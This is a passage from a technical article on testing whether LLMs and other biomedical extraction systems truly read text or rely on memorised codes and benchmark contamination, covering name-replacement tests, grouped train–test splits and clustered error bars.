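| Other HPO synonyms | 11.2% | 92.7% | – |
| Synonyms from SNOMED CT | 3.7% | 24.8% | 39.6% |
| Lay terms written by ChatGPT | 4.6% | 23.1% | 26.5% |
| Standard names with one wrong letter | 10.2% | 36% | 45% |

In this test, the model can work out the answer by recognising that "undeveloped hippocampus" means the same as "hypoplastic hippocampus" and returning the code it has stored. The 92.7% score shows that a fine-tuned model can do this when it has learned several names for each concept.

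That figure probably overstates the model's ability, though, because many HPO synonyms are close variants of each other, such as "hypacusis" and "hypoacusis". On names from outside the HPO, accuracy fell to about a quarter, and an ordinary word search did better, although the search had every HPO synonym available and the model had trained on half. The models also struggled with familiar names when the question was worded differently from the training sentences, a problem that Pericharla and colleagues tried to avoid with their five versions of each question.

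A report of "generalisation" to unseen terms therefore has to specify whether the name or the code was new. Giving the model a new name for a familiar code tests whether it recognises the concept, while asking for a new arbitrary code tests only whether it had already stored that code.

### Scoring the concept separately from its code

An arbitrary code can't be worked out from the term's name, so a model without a lookup table can get it right only by recalling it or guessing. Whether the model gets an unseen code right is therefore no evidence of whether it understands the term.

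SNOMED CT codes are a partial exception, because the last digit follows from the others by a fixed formula. The formula can help detect a malformed code, but it can't be used to find the right code for a concept. LLMs also don't follow it reliably. In most of Born and colleagues' tests, a wrong last digit was the fault in more than 99% of the malformed codes.

An ordinary accuracy score mixes recall of the code with choice of the concept. In Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, GPT-4o had to match 1,820 descriptions of neurological signs to HPO terms and give their codes. It succeeded for 62%, and in most of the failures the term was right or nearly right but the code was wrong. (Its 8.8% on the whole HPO in the fine-tuning study is much lower, probably because so many HPO terms are rarer than the signs in this test.)

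Other studies contain similar cases. Born and colleagues report that when GPT-5.2 was asked for the SNOMED CT code for "MCV", the average volume of red blood cells, it sometimes gave 787-2, which is a correct code for the test in LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* (2025), ChatGPT-4o named 117 HPO terms from photographs of patients. It gave the wrong code for 67 of them, and 40 of the 117 terms did not exist, so at least 27 answers paired a real term with a wrong code.

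The two abilities are easy to score separately. A tester can have the model name the concept, check the name, and then check the code only where the name was right. In this invented example, two models have the same overall accuracy:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right concept | 90% | 50% |
| Right code, when the concept is right | 50% | 90% |
| **Right concept and code** | **45%** | **45%** |
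| **With codes from a table** | **90%** | **50%** |

Model C is far more useful because a table can supply the codes it lacks. Model D's mistakes are in identifying the concept the writer meant, which a table can't correct.

Ordinary software can easily look up a code. In 2024, *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* compared GPT-3.5 with and without an external lookup on 100 random Gene Ontology terms. GPT-3.5 returned 98 correct codes with the lookup and three without. Because the questions contained the terms, this result shows that a table can replace recall of codes, but it doesn't show that the system can choose concepts from clinical text.

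When Hier and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 candidate terms with their codes, its accuracy rose from 62% to 85%. The list supplied the codes but also narrowed the choice of concept, so the 23-point gain can't be attributed to the codes alone. A cleaner test would have the model name the concept without help and then have a program look up the code.

A lookup also depends on the name matching an entry. In *Parallel sequence tagging for concept recognition*, Furrer, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2022) used a BERT-based model that labels words directly with codes, so it can never output a code that is missing from its training data. They also tried using a model only to find mentions and a dictionary to assign the codes. For concepts absent from training, this second method found 73.5% of protein mentions but only 24.5% of anatomy mentions and 14.0% of mentions of biological processes. The dictionary had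 codes for the new concepts, but the system still had to find each mention and match its wording to a listed name.

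## Replacing names and labels to test what an LLM has memorised

Researchers who fine-tune an LLM on codes know which codes it has trained on, so they can score the others separately. They can rarely do this for pretraining. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) says that most developers neither release nor properly document their pretraining data.

Testers who can't inspect the training data can change the test data instead. In a replacement test, they change names or labels so that memorised answers no longer apply, then score the model again. A lower score may mean that the model had relied on those answers, but the change may also have made the test harder.

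### Why a search of the training data can miss the test set

A few developers publish their pretraining data, which anyone can search for test sentences. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) explains that such a search is unreliable because an exact search will miss a benchmark that appears in the data in another file format, or with different spacing and punctuation. Although a match proves that the model was exposed to the item, a failed search is only weak evidence that it was not.

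Li and Flanigan prompted LLMs to reproduce training examples for various tasks. Several GPT-3 models did so, and each later version produced more. On Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, they counted how often each model wrote exactly the published answer. Across models, this count had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. They take this correlation as strong evidence of contamination, although a more capable model would also match more published answers without having seen them.

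*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) cites several studies, including one by Sainz and colleagues from 2023, which indicate that parts of some extraction benchmarks had leaked into LLM training data. An LLM can also answer from memory without having seen the benchmark, because its training data includes many ordinary articles about the people, places and drugs in the test sentences.

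### Paraphrased test items

Developers usually try to keep test items out of the training data by removing texts that share long sequences of words with them, but this doesn't catch paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call the presence of such paraphrases "soft contamination" and look for it in the training data of Olmo 3, an open LLM with 7 billion parameters. They took 1% of the pretraining text and all the later fine-tuning data, used vectors to find the texts closest in meaning to each test item, and had an LLM judge whether those texts were equivalent to the item.

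Researchers found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and for 77.5% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic word for word, even though the model's developers had used ZebraLogic to evaluate it.

Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, using either exact copies of the items or rewrites made by several methods, and tested it on both halves.

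| Accuracy | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Rewritten: trained half | Rewritten: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |

On MuSR, training on rewritten items raised accuracy by about 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did. Accuracy rose equally on the other half of the benchmark, so the model can't simply have recalled individual answers. It seems to have learned to solve this particular kind of puzzle, because its accuracy on a different set of detective stories hardly changed. On ZebraLogic, training on rewritten items barely improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The training answers also included reasoning written by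 a stronger LLM, and the gain was larger when that LLM was better, so some of the improvement may come from imitating it.

A much smaller amount of rewritten material still raised the model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 rewritten MuSR items into 10,000 training texts, a proportion they based on how often equivalents of MBPP problems occurred in the Olmo 3 data. The model scored 66.4% on the mysteries it had trained on in rewritten form, compared with 50.0% after training on clean texts alone. It scored 54.4% on the remaining mysteries.

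None of these benchmarks involves extraction, where soft contamination is harder to define. Suppose the test sentence says that a patient developed ataxia from phenytoin, and the pretraining data contain another article about the same side effect. That article could count as a paraphrase of the test sentence or as ordinary medical literature. Either way, the model can return the triple without reading the sentence. No filter could remove all such articles without removing much of what doctors have written about phenytoin. A replacement test avoids the problem because the tester doesn't need to know where the model learned the fact.

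### Replacing the labels

Zhan and colleagues changed the labels but not the text of CoNLL2003, a benchmark of English news in which systems mark people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. They replaced the usual abbreviations, such as LOC for a location, with the letters A to D in both the training and test data. In the sentence "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend", for example, Havel and Albright get the label B and Czech gets D.

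They then fine-tuned eight small Llama and Qwen models on three versions of the data. The first had the usual labels. The second had letters instead, with each letter explained in the prompt. The third had letters without explanations, so the models had to learn their meaning from the training examples.

| F1 on CoNLL2003 | Usual labels | Letters, explained | Letters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.83 | 93.70 | 93.65 |
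| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.24 | 90.51 | 91.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.59 | 93.19 | 93.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 88.87 | 87.70 | 87.76 |
| **Average of all eight** | **91.28** | **90.66** | **90.86** |

F1 fell by an average of 0.62 points with explanations and 0.42 without. In a revised version of the paper, these changes are smaller, a loss of 0.17 with explanations and a gain of 0.01 without. The revision also adds a corrected copy of the benchmark, on which F1 changes by at most 0.04 points. In other new tests, the models get five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues conclude that LLMs do not depend heavily on memorised pairs of entities and labels.

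The results support only the narrower conclusion that the models don't need the usual names for the labels. A lookup table built from the training data doesn't need them either. If the training data label "Austria" as C instead of LOC, the table stores C and returns it whenever "Austria" occurs in the test. The same answers are correct as before, so the table's F1 doesn't change. A system that only memorised pairs would therefore do better on this test than any of the eight LLMs.

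Train-test overlap also stays the same, so a model fine-tuned on 14,041 relabelled sentences can learn the new label for each seen mention.

Using five examples instead of fine-tuning removes nearly all of this overlap, but the model keeps what it learned in pretraining. An LLM can recall that Austria is a country, work out from the prompt that C stands for places, and answer C without considering the rest of the sentence. The few-shot test is better suited to detecting a model that has memorised the annotated benchmark, including its labels, because such a model might write LOC even though the prompt uses C.

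Zhan and colleagues describe an error that suggests stored knowledge about strings affects an LLM's answers. In a sentence about "Permian cash prices", the annotators marked "Permian" as miscellaneous, following a rule for adjectives made from names. A BERT-based model labelled it correctly, but Llama 3.1 8B labelled it "location". The researchers attribute this to Llama having learned in pretraining that the Permian is a region. Wrong types made up 38.2% of Llama's errors and 29.0% of the BERT-based model's. Llama had the higher F1 overall, so its stored knowledge about names probably helped more often than it hurt.

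### Replacing the names

Changing the names does hide the original strings. The procedure is:

1. Find every mention in the test document and its type.
2. Choose a new name of the same type for each entity, and use it wherever the entity occurs.
3. Leave all the other words as they are.
4. Update the marked answers and score the model on both versions.

*Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020) applied this to NER, using names from various countries. In one example, "Defender Hassan Abbas rose to intercept" becomes "Defender Ritwika Tomar rose to intercept". The words "defender" and "rose" still show that the name belongs to a person, so a system that uses them should have no trouble. (Swapping the head and tail of a relation is a different test, because the names stay the same and the correct answer changes.)

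*How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) introduced ENTRE, a similar procedure for relation extraction that replaces names with random names of the same type, and applied it to the TACRED test set. TACRED has many wrong entity types, so the researchers first re-annotated the names with a BERT model and checked the results by hand. They also saw a problem with miscellaneous names, a category that can include both wars and languages. If the name of a war replaced the name of a language, the sentence would probably stop making sense.

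Both tests predate most current LLMs, but the method has not changed. A swap tests different things depending on the new name. Suppose "Austria" and "Hungary" both occur in a benchmark's training set, "Bhutan" does not, and "Velmora" is an invented country. The table lists the stored information that could still help a system label each name in a test sentence.

| Change to a sentence about Austria | Training-set dictionary | Facts about Austria | Knowledge that the string names a place |
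|---|---|---|---|
| New label throughout the benchmark | Still helps | Still help | Still helps |
| "Austria" becomes "Hungary" | Still helps | No longer apply | Still helps |
| "Austria" becomes "Bhutan" | No entry | No longer apply | Still helps |
| "Austria" becomes "Velmora" | No entry | No longer apply | None |

For NER, replacing one well-known country with another can't show whether the model has memorised which strings are countries. Only unfamiliar names can test that, and even their form may reveal the entity type. For example, "Greenfield University" is obviously an organisation, whether or not it exists.

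For relations, swapping in other well-known names is more informative. If two other famous people replace Booth and Lincoln, the model may still identify both as people, but having memorised that Booth killed Lincoln does not help it. The new pair must not have a known relation, or the test will replace one memorised answer with another.

### How much LLMs lose when the names change

The effect can be small when a document contains everything the model needs. *MemoReason* (2026) gave three LLMs 400 questions about documents in which researchers had changed names, numbers and dates without changing the correct answers. These are the results for OLMo 3 7B Instruct:

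| Version of the documents | Accuracy | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.25% | – |
| New numbers and dates | 57.65% | −0.60 (−3.25 to +2.08) |
| New names | 54.47% | −3.78 (−6.73 to −0.83) |
| All of them new | 53.65% | −4.60 (−7.72 to −1.52) |

The model lost about four points when the names were new, a real loss but a small part of its score. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.45 points when only the numbers and dates were new. The confidence intervals show that with only 400 questions, a two-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

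The loss can be much larger if the model has memorised the benchmark. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) tested Bloomz, an open LLM that appears to have memorised translations from the FLORES benchmark. It scored the model's output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale of 0 to 100. Replacing one name in each sentence lowered the score by 5 to 10 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 10 to 20. A competent translator would have changed the names and translated the rest as before.

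The biggest losses come from tasks where the input doesn't fully determine the answer. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLMs to repair errors in tables, a task related to extraction because the model has to produce the correct value for each field. They compared the original tables with copies in which they had replaced the real names with fictitious ones, some made of English words and others of meaningless syllables.

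One of their tables lists films, some with a range of years where the correct answer is a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year for 91% of the films with real names, 18% of those with word-based names and 13% of those with syllable names. The ranges were the same with all three kinds of name, so the model had apparently memorised the real films' release years.

The drop doesn't necessarily show a failure to read, because the prompt didn't state the rule for choosing the year. The right answer was the middle year in 167 of 190 cases, but a careful person with only the table would have had to guess. Another table lists hospitals, and nearly all its errors replace a letter with "x". Anyone who knows the city can repair "Birminghxm", but a string of meaningless syllables offers few clues to the missing letter. On the names and addresses in this table, the F1 scores of three commercial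 models fell by 0.59 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Yang and colleagues also gave the models parts of the benchmark tables to continue and found no evidence that they had memorised the rows. So even a very large drop after renaming doesn't prove contamination, because knowledge of real films and hospitals could produce it.

For relations, the closest comparison is Efeoglu and Paschke's test of family relations, in which invented names barely changed the scores of small LLMs. Together, these results suggest that testers should check whether the text alone is enough to answer each item before they interpret a drop in scores.

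### Unfamiliar words make a test harder

A rare or invented name can be difficult for an LLM for reasons unrelated to stored answers. For instance, the LLM processes the name as a series of short fragments and may miscopy it.

Ruzzetti and colleagues measured a similar effect with ordinary words. They replaced nouns and verbs in eight language tests with synonyms, which were generally rarer than the originals. The tests don't involve extraction, and the four models, from the open OLMo and Pythia families, are small and now dated. These are the results for OLMo 7B on four of the tests:

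| Test | Original words | Synonyms | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 70.8% | 54.0% | −24% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 79.2% | 64.6% | −18% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 85.0% | 65.0% | −24% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 69.1% | 62.3% | −10% |

Across all four models, accuracy fell by 16% to 27.5% in relative terms on the first three tests, by 7% to 10% on WinoGrande and by 7% to 16% on four tests of grammar. On COPA, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, OLMo 7B's margin above chance fell by more than half.

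The models had probably not memorised the test items. Ruzzetti and colleagues applied several standard measures of memorisation, such as whether a model could complete an item from its first half, and these did not predict which questions the model answered correctly. Familiar wording evidently helps an LLM even when it hasn't memorised the answer.

Some of the loss may come from the synonyms themselves. The researchers had another LLM compare samples of the original and altered sentences, and it classified about 95% of the pairs as having the same meaning. But a sentence can keep its meaning and still sound unnatural, because dictionary synonyms don't always fit the same context.

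### Equally common names as a control

Testers can separate these effects by replacing each name twice, once with a name that is about as common as the original and once with a rare one. The total drop then splits into two parts:

**original − rare = (original − equally common) + (equally common − rare).**

Here is an invented result for a relation-extraction test:

| Names in the test sentences | F1 |
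|---|---|
| Original | 88 |
| Different but equally common | 85 |
| Rare | 76 |

A tester who used only rare names would find a 12-point drop and might blame memorised facts. With the control, the tester can see that nine of those points come from the difference between common and rare names, neither of which had any connection with the original sentences. At most about three points reflect something the model had memorised about the original people and places.

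The control requires estimating how common each name is. Ruzzetti and colleagues used a public index that counts how many training documents contain a given word sequence, and testers could look up names in the same way. For a closed model, counts from an open collection of web text are only a rough guide. The new names should also resemble the originals in length, language and form. Several random sets are better than one, since a single set may be unusually easy or hard.

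Yang and colleagues used two kinds of fictitious name for a similar purpose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on film years fell by 73 points when word-based titles replaced the real ones, and by another five when the titles were meaningless syllables. Odd spelling therefore explains little of the total loss. Neither kind of title belonged to a known film, which is consistent with the conclusion that the model had relied on memorised information about the real films.

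### Sentences that become false or odd

A swap can also make a sentence contradict a fact the model has memorised. If "Hungary" replaces "Austria" in "Vienna, the capital of Austria", the text states the triple (Vienna, capital of, Hungary), and a benchmark that scores extraction from the text should count that triple as correct. An LLM that omits it may have failed to use the text, or it may have interpreted the sentence correctly and left the triple out because it is false.

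How often this happens depends strongly on the instructions. Yang and colleagues assigned new directors to well-known films and treated these assignments as correct. With the standard prompt, which asked for errors to be repaired, commercial models changed between 68% and 100% of them back to the real directors, a reasonable response to a request to correct a table. With a prompt to rely on the evidence in the table, the rate fell to between 0% and 40.4%, depending on the model. The changes that models still made under this second prompt are better evidence of stored facts overriding the input. Prompts for replacement tests should likewise instruct the model to give the text precedence over outside knowledge.

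Invented names avoid this conflict because the model has no facts about them, but they are again unfamiliar, which makes the task harder. Any replacement can also leave details that no longer match. A woman's name may replace a man's while "his" remains in the next sentence, or "Hungary" may replace "Austria" while "Austrian" stays. In Yang and colleagues' hospital table, the random postcodes no longer fit the states beside them. One check is to have people annotate a sample of the altered sentences. If they also depart from the expected answers more often than they did on the original sentences, the replacements are at least partly responsible for the model's additional errors.

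A name swap may also change too little. A model that has memorised the annotated original might still recognise the rest of the sentence and recall that the second and third words are a person's name. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* found signs of this. Even with every name changed, the order of scores across language pairs stayed largely the same for each target language, and the researchers conclude that memorised translations were still the main factor. In tests of computer programs, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) found that superficial renaming failed to expose a stored table of answers, whereas deeper rewriting raised the table's failure rate from 0% to 98.6%.

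### Documents written after the training cutoff

Testing on new documents removes the memorised wording as well as the names. The simplest kind are documents published after the model's training cutoff, the date when its developers finished collecting training data. Unlike a name swap, new documents don't provide two versions of the same sentence, so any difference from the old score may reflect easier or harder material.

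Li and Flanigan compared 12 LLMs on datasets released before and after each model's cutoff. For each dataset, they checked whether the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. The models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, and rarely by a statistically significant margin on the newer ones. To check whether the newer datasets were harder, they fine-tuned smaller models on each dataset and found no trend in accuracy by year of release.

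The LLMs in that study date from 2020 to 2023, so its low scores on new datasets don't show what current models can do. The method still works, but a dataset released after a model's cutoff isn't necessarily new to the model. For example, the later GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on FOMC, a central-bank statement dataset released after their cutoff. Its creators had already tested GPT-3 models on it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used the data from those tests to update its models.

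Testing on new documents controls for memory of the benchmark but not for knowledge of the people and things the documents mention, because new documents also contain names from older ones. Yang and colleagues built a fresh version of their hospital table from a July 2026 registry, and 33 of its 34 hospitals were in the original. For the fresh version of their films table, they used other real films. On columns such as title and director, all four commercial models scored 0.17 to 0.42 higher in F1 on these films than on the fictitious word-based titles.

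A user may want the LLM to draw on what it has memorised. A hospital's future notes will mention diseases and drugs that the LLM already knows, so a test full of invented diseases would underestimate how well it will do on those notes. Invented material is more useful for finding out whether the LLM can work from the text alone.

### Documents invented for the test

For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had writers invent 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, including news stories, company policies and folklore about imaginary people and places. One reports a ransomware attack on Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions about each document. The benchmark tests question answering, but the same approach would work for extraction if annotators marked the mentions and relations in the invented text.

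The researchers tested 16 LLMs on both RepLiQA and TriviaQA, an older set of questions about real facts, and all of them had higher recall on TriviaQA. Command R+'s recall on RepLiQA was half its recall on TriviaQA. This alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because the benchmarks differ in their documents and questions as well as in whether the facts are real.

Monteiro and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they asked some of the models the same questions without the documents. Recall on TriviaQA did not drop significantly, and rose slightly for the GPT models, but recall on RepLiQA was poor. The models could therefore have answered many TriviaQA questions from memory, but needed the documents for RepLiQA. These models are now several generations old, but a run without the text is still a useful control. For relation extraction, the same control gives the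 model only the two names, as Peng and colleagues did with BERT. If the model can still name the relation, a correct answer with the sentence included doesn't show that it used the sentence.

About a fifth of RepLiQA's questions have no answer in the document, and models should mark these as unanswerable. An extraction test can similarly include sentences that mention two entities but state no relation between them.

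Invented documents take a long time to produce and become less useful once they are public. Each document in RepLiQA took between an hour and an hour and a half to write and annotate, or at least 18,000 hours for the whole set. The researchers divided the set into five parts and scheduled their release between June 2024 and June 2025, so that later parts would remain unseen for longer. They considered the first part potentially leaked even before its release, because they had sent it to commercial LLM providers to run their own tests. The release schedule is now complete, so the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include all five parts, and a tester would need to write new documents or replace the names in the old ones.

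## A procedure for separating lookup from extraction

No single test fully determines whether a system scores low because it relies on stored answers or because the material is harder. Running several tests in order on the same system narrows down the explanation.

### Seven steps on one invented benchmark

Suppose a company sells a system that assigns SNOMED CT concepts to diagnoses in hospital notes. The test set has 1,000 marked mentions in 100 notes, and the training set has 4,000 mentions in another 400. The system first looks up each mention in a dictionary of the training annotations. If it finds no match, an LLM chooses among candidates from the terminology, with eight retrieved training sentences in its prompt. The system gets 852 mentions right, or 85.2%.

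| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | "The system can code diagnoses that its training notes don't contain" |
| 2. Measure overlap | 700 seen mentions, 180 new names for training concepts, 120 mentions of new concepts |
| 3. Run the lookup baseline | 665 of 1,000 right (66.5%) |
| 4. Score the groups separately | Seen mentions 96% (672 of 700), new names 70% (126 of 180), new concepts 45% (54 of 120) |
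| 5. Switch off the training answers | Seen mentions 80% (560 of 700), unseen mentions 56% (168 of 300), all 72.8% |
| 6. Re-split by concept | 490 of 1,000 right (49%) |
| 7. Replace the names, with training answers still off | Equally common diagnoses 71.9%, rare diagnoses 63.5% |

**Fixing the claim** determines which result counts and which aids the system may use. Here the system may consult the terminology but gets no credit for repeating training answers. If the company claimed only to save time at the hospital that supplied the notes, 85.2% would be the relevant figure. Writing the claim down first stops the company from picking the most flattering number later. Even then, if every note comes from one hospital, no analysis of them can show how well the system works at another.

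**Measuring overlap** shows that 70% of the test mentions also occur in the training set, but not whether the system uses the repeats. Sentences need checking as well as names. On BC2GM, a benchmark of gene names, Elangovan and colleagues found that BERT's recall was 3.3 points higher on names that occur in the training set than on other names, and 9.5 points higher on texts fairly similar to a training text than on the least similar ones.

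The lookup baseline produces 66.5% of the answers without a model. The system being evaluated could still have worked out those answers from the text, so the baseline can't show how the system reached them.

The system is about 85% accurate overall, but scoring the groups separately shows that it gets 96% of seen mentions right and 60% of unseen ones. The 36-point gap might come from stored answers or from harder names among the unseen mentions.

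**Switching off the training answers** helps to separate those causes. The company deletes the training annotations from every list the system searches and removes the retrieved sentences from the prompt. The gap shrinks to 24 points, and this remaining gap can't come from answers the company supplied. Either the unseen mentions are harder, or the LLM learned more of the seen ones in pretraining. If the LLM were fine-tuned, the company would also have to run the version from before fine-tuning.

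**Re-splitting by concept** gives a more reliable estimate of accuracy on new concepts. The original test set had only 24 of them, with five mentions each. The company pools all 5,000 mentions, divides them so that no concept or mention string appears in both the training and test sets, and rebuilds the system. The new test set has 1,000 mentions of 200 concepts, and the system gets 49% right. It had no training labels for those concepts, though pretraining could still have helped.

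**The replacement test** checks whether the LLM has memorised the test notes. Swapping each diagnosis for an equally common one, and updating the answer to match, lowers the score by only 0.9 points, so the LLM probably isn't reproducing annotated notes from its pretraining data. The score drops further with rare diagnoses, which could be because they are harder to extract or because the LLM has memorised fewer rare codes.

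None of this shows that the system uses the sentence, because most diagnoses have names that identify the concept without it. Ambiguous abbreviations are a better test. Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues (2026), in *SynCABEL*, give the example of "AS", which can mean aortic stenosis or ankylosing spondylitis. If the company rewrites 50 sentences so that the other meaning becomes correct, and the system still gives the old meaning in 17, then in those 17 it is giving a usual answer regardless of the sentence.

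The company's claim therefore rests on the 49%, not the 85.2%.

### How to build a grouped split

A random split can put nearly identical items in both the training and test sets. In AIMed, a benchmark of protein interactions, a sentence that names several proteins produces a separate item for each pair. When Elangovan and colleagues kept all items from a document on the same side of the split, BioBERT's F1 fell from 77.9 to 64.4, and two older networks also lost 13 to 14 points. The researchers had replaced every protein name with a neutral marker, so memorised names can't explain the drop.

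The general method treats items as points in a network. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, describe it for proteins and other biochemical data, and it works the same way for text:

1. Decide what must not cross the split, such as a mention string, a concept, a layout or a document.
2. Link every two items that share it. For near-duplicates, link items whose similarity passes a threshold.
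3. Put items in the same group if a chain of links connects them, even if they share nothing directly.
4. Sort the groups from largest to smallest. Give each one whole to the side that is furthest below its target size.
5. Check that no link crosses the split.

Suppose 100 items form groups of 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4, and the targets are 80 for training and 20 for testing. The groups of 40 and 25 go to training, which then needs 15 more items while the test set needs 20. The group of 15 therefore goes to the test set. The group of 10 goes to training, and both sets then need 5 more items. If ties go to training, the group of 6 goes there too, and the group of 4 goes to the test set, which ends up with 19 items.

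*Critical Mass* (2026) uses this largest-first rule on a library of about 228,000 chemical structures and hits its targets of 80%, 10% and 10% almost exactly. The rule works well when there are many small groups.

### When the groups chain into one block

Chains can join items that have nothing in common. If one note mentions ataxia and tremor, another mentions tremor and rash, and a third mentions rash and fever, all three end up in one group. With a few hundred notes and a word as common as "fever", nearly all the notes end up in the same group.

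In *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, Zheng and Xu (2026) measured this in six collections of instructions and similar documents. They linked passages with nearly the same content, then passages from the same document, then used both kinds of link together.

| Share of passages in the largest group | Same content | Same document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
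| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| The other four | 0.2–1.9% | 0.1–0.9% | 1.5–13.8% |

A block containing 41.6% of the data still fits in the training set if the test set needs only 20%, but a block containing 98.8% leaves almost nothing to test on. Zheng and Xu also report the effective number of groups, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared group shares. Ten equal groups give 10, while Doc2Dial with both kinds of link gives 1.02. Builders should check both figures before training.

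There are several ways out, all with a cost.

The simplest option is to drop one kind of link, chosen according to the claim being tested. The invented company keeps all mentions of a concept in the same set but lets a note supply mentions to both the training and test sets. That is tolerable for entity linking, where the mentions are already marked, although the model may train on other parts of a test note. It would be worse for finding mentions, because removing the labels of test concepts from a training note would teach the model that those names are not mentions. The builders would have to remove the sentences containing those names as well.

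Builders can also require two items to be more similar before linking them. In *Critical Mass*, halving the maximum distance at which two molecules count as related cut the largest group from 95.5% of the library to 26.5%. This made the split usable, but pairs whose distance fell between the old and new limits could then end up on opposite sides of it.

Lavertu and colleagues instead cut a large block into communities, which are clusters with many links inside and few to the outside. They assign whole communities to each side, then delete every training item still linked to a test item. This keeps the guarantee but loses some training data. *GraphPart*, a method for biological sequences, stops groups from growing past the size of a partition, then moves or removes any items that still violate the similarity limit. No known efficient method always finds the best split. *Data splitting to avoid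 information leakage with DataSAIL* proves that its version of the problem is NP-hard, so practical tools compute good approximations.

### The cost in altered label frequencies

The largest-first rule tends to put the most common concepts in the training set, as it did with the groups of 40 and 25. A test set built this way has too many rare diagnoses and may leave out the common ones. *Critical Mass* reports a similar shift in its library, where the median molecule is heavier in the held-out data than in the training data.

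Changing the frequencies can change a score even if the system's ability stays the same. In BC3ACT, a benchmark for spotting texts about protein interactions, 50% of the training texts are relevant, compared with 17% of the test texts. Elangovan and colleagues trained a BERT model that found 84.1% of the relevant test texts with a precision of 45.1%. If it made mistakes at the same rates on a test set where half the texts were relevant, its precision would be about 80%.

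*GraphPart* limits this effect by giving each side roughly the same number of items with each label. That can't work when the label is the concept itself, because each concept is on one side only. Builders can still balance broader categories, such as disease and drug, and report scores by how common a concept is. They can also assign groups at random several times, within the size limits, to see how much the result depends on any one division.

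Even a grouped split may overestimate performance on new data. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared ways of splitting data on seven language tasks, none of them extraction, and also tested each system on new samples from similar sources. Random splits usually overestimated performance on the new samples. Splits designed to make the test data as different as possible from the training data gave closer estimates, but still overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks.

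The choice of split also changed which system scored higher. A grammatical tagger with an extra output layer beat the version without it on random splits but lost to it on new text. Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets or, if those aren't available, deliberately biased splits. The company would therefore need to collect notes from other hospitals if it wants to sell there.

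### How many independent items a test contains

A system that doesn't know the code for a disease will usually fail every time the disease occurs, so five mentions of it provide little more evidence than one. Leaman and colleagues give a similar warning about repeated names within an article. The usual margin of error counts each mention as separate evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

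When groups are of equal size, a standard formula from survey research gives the correction:

**multiplier for the standard error = √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ),**

where m is the number of mentions per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, the mentions are independent and the multiplier is 1. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single item.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions on LLM benchmarks. The score on 100 maths problems varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10.

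Suppose ρ is 0.7 for the invented benchmark, where each new concept has five mentions. The multiplier is then 1.95, so the 45% on new concepts in the original test set has a margin of error of 17 points instead of 9. The 49% after the re-split has a margin of 6 points, because it comes from 200 concepts instead of 24.

When group sizes vary, evaluators can resample instead of using the formula. They draw as many concepts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, take all the mentions of each, and recalculate the score. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Mentions can be related by sharing a document as well as a concept, so it is safest to resample by documents too and report the wider interval.

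Remaki and colleagues resampled documents to estimate intervals for their entity-linking system's scores. On concepts absent from training, the system scored 30.2% (28.1% to 32.4%) on SPACCC, a set of 1,000 Spanish case reports, and 62.4% (56.4% to 68.7%) on QUAERO-EMEA, a small French set. The QUAERO-EMEA score is less precise, which a reader might miss without the intervals.

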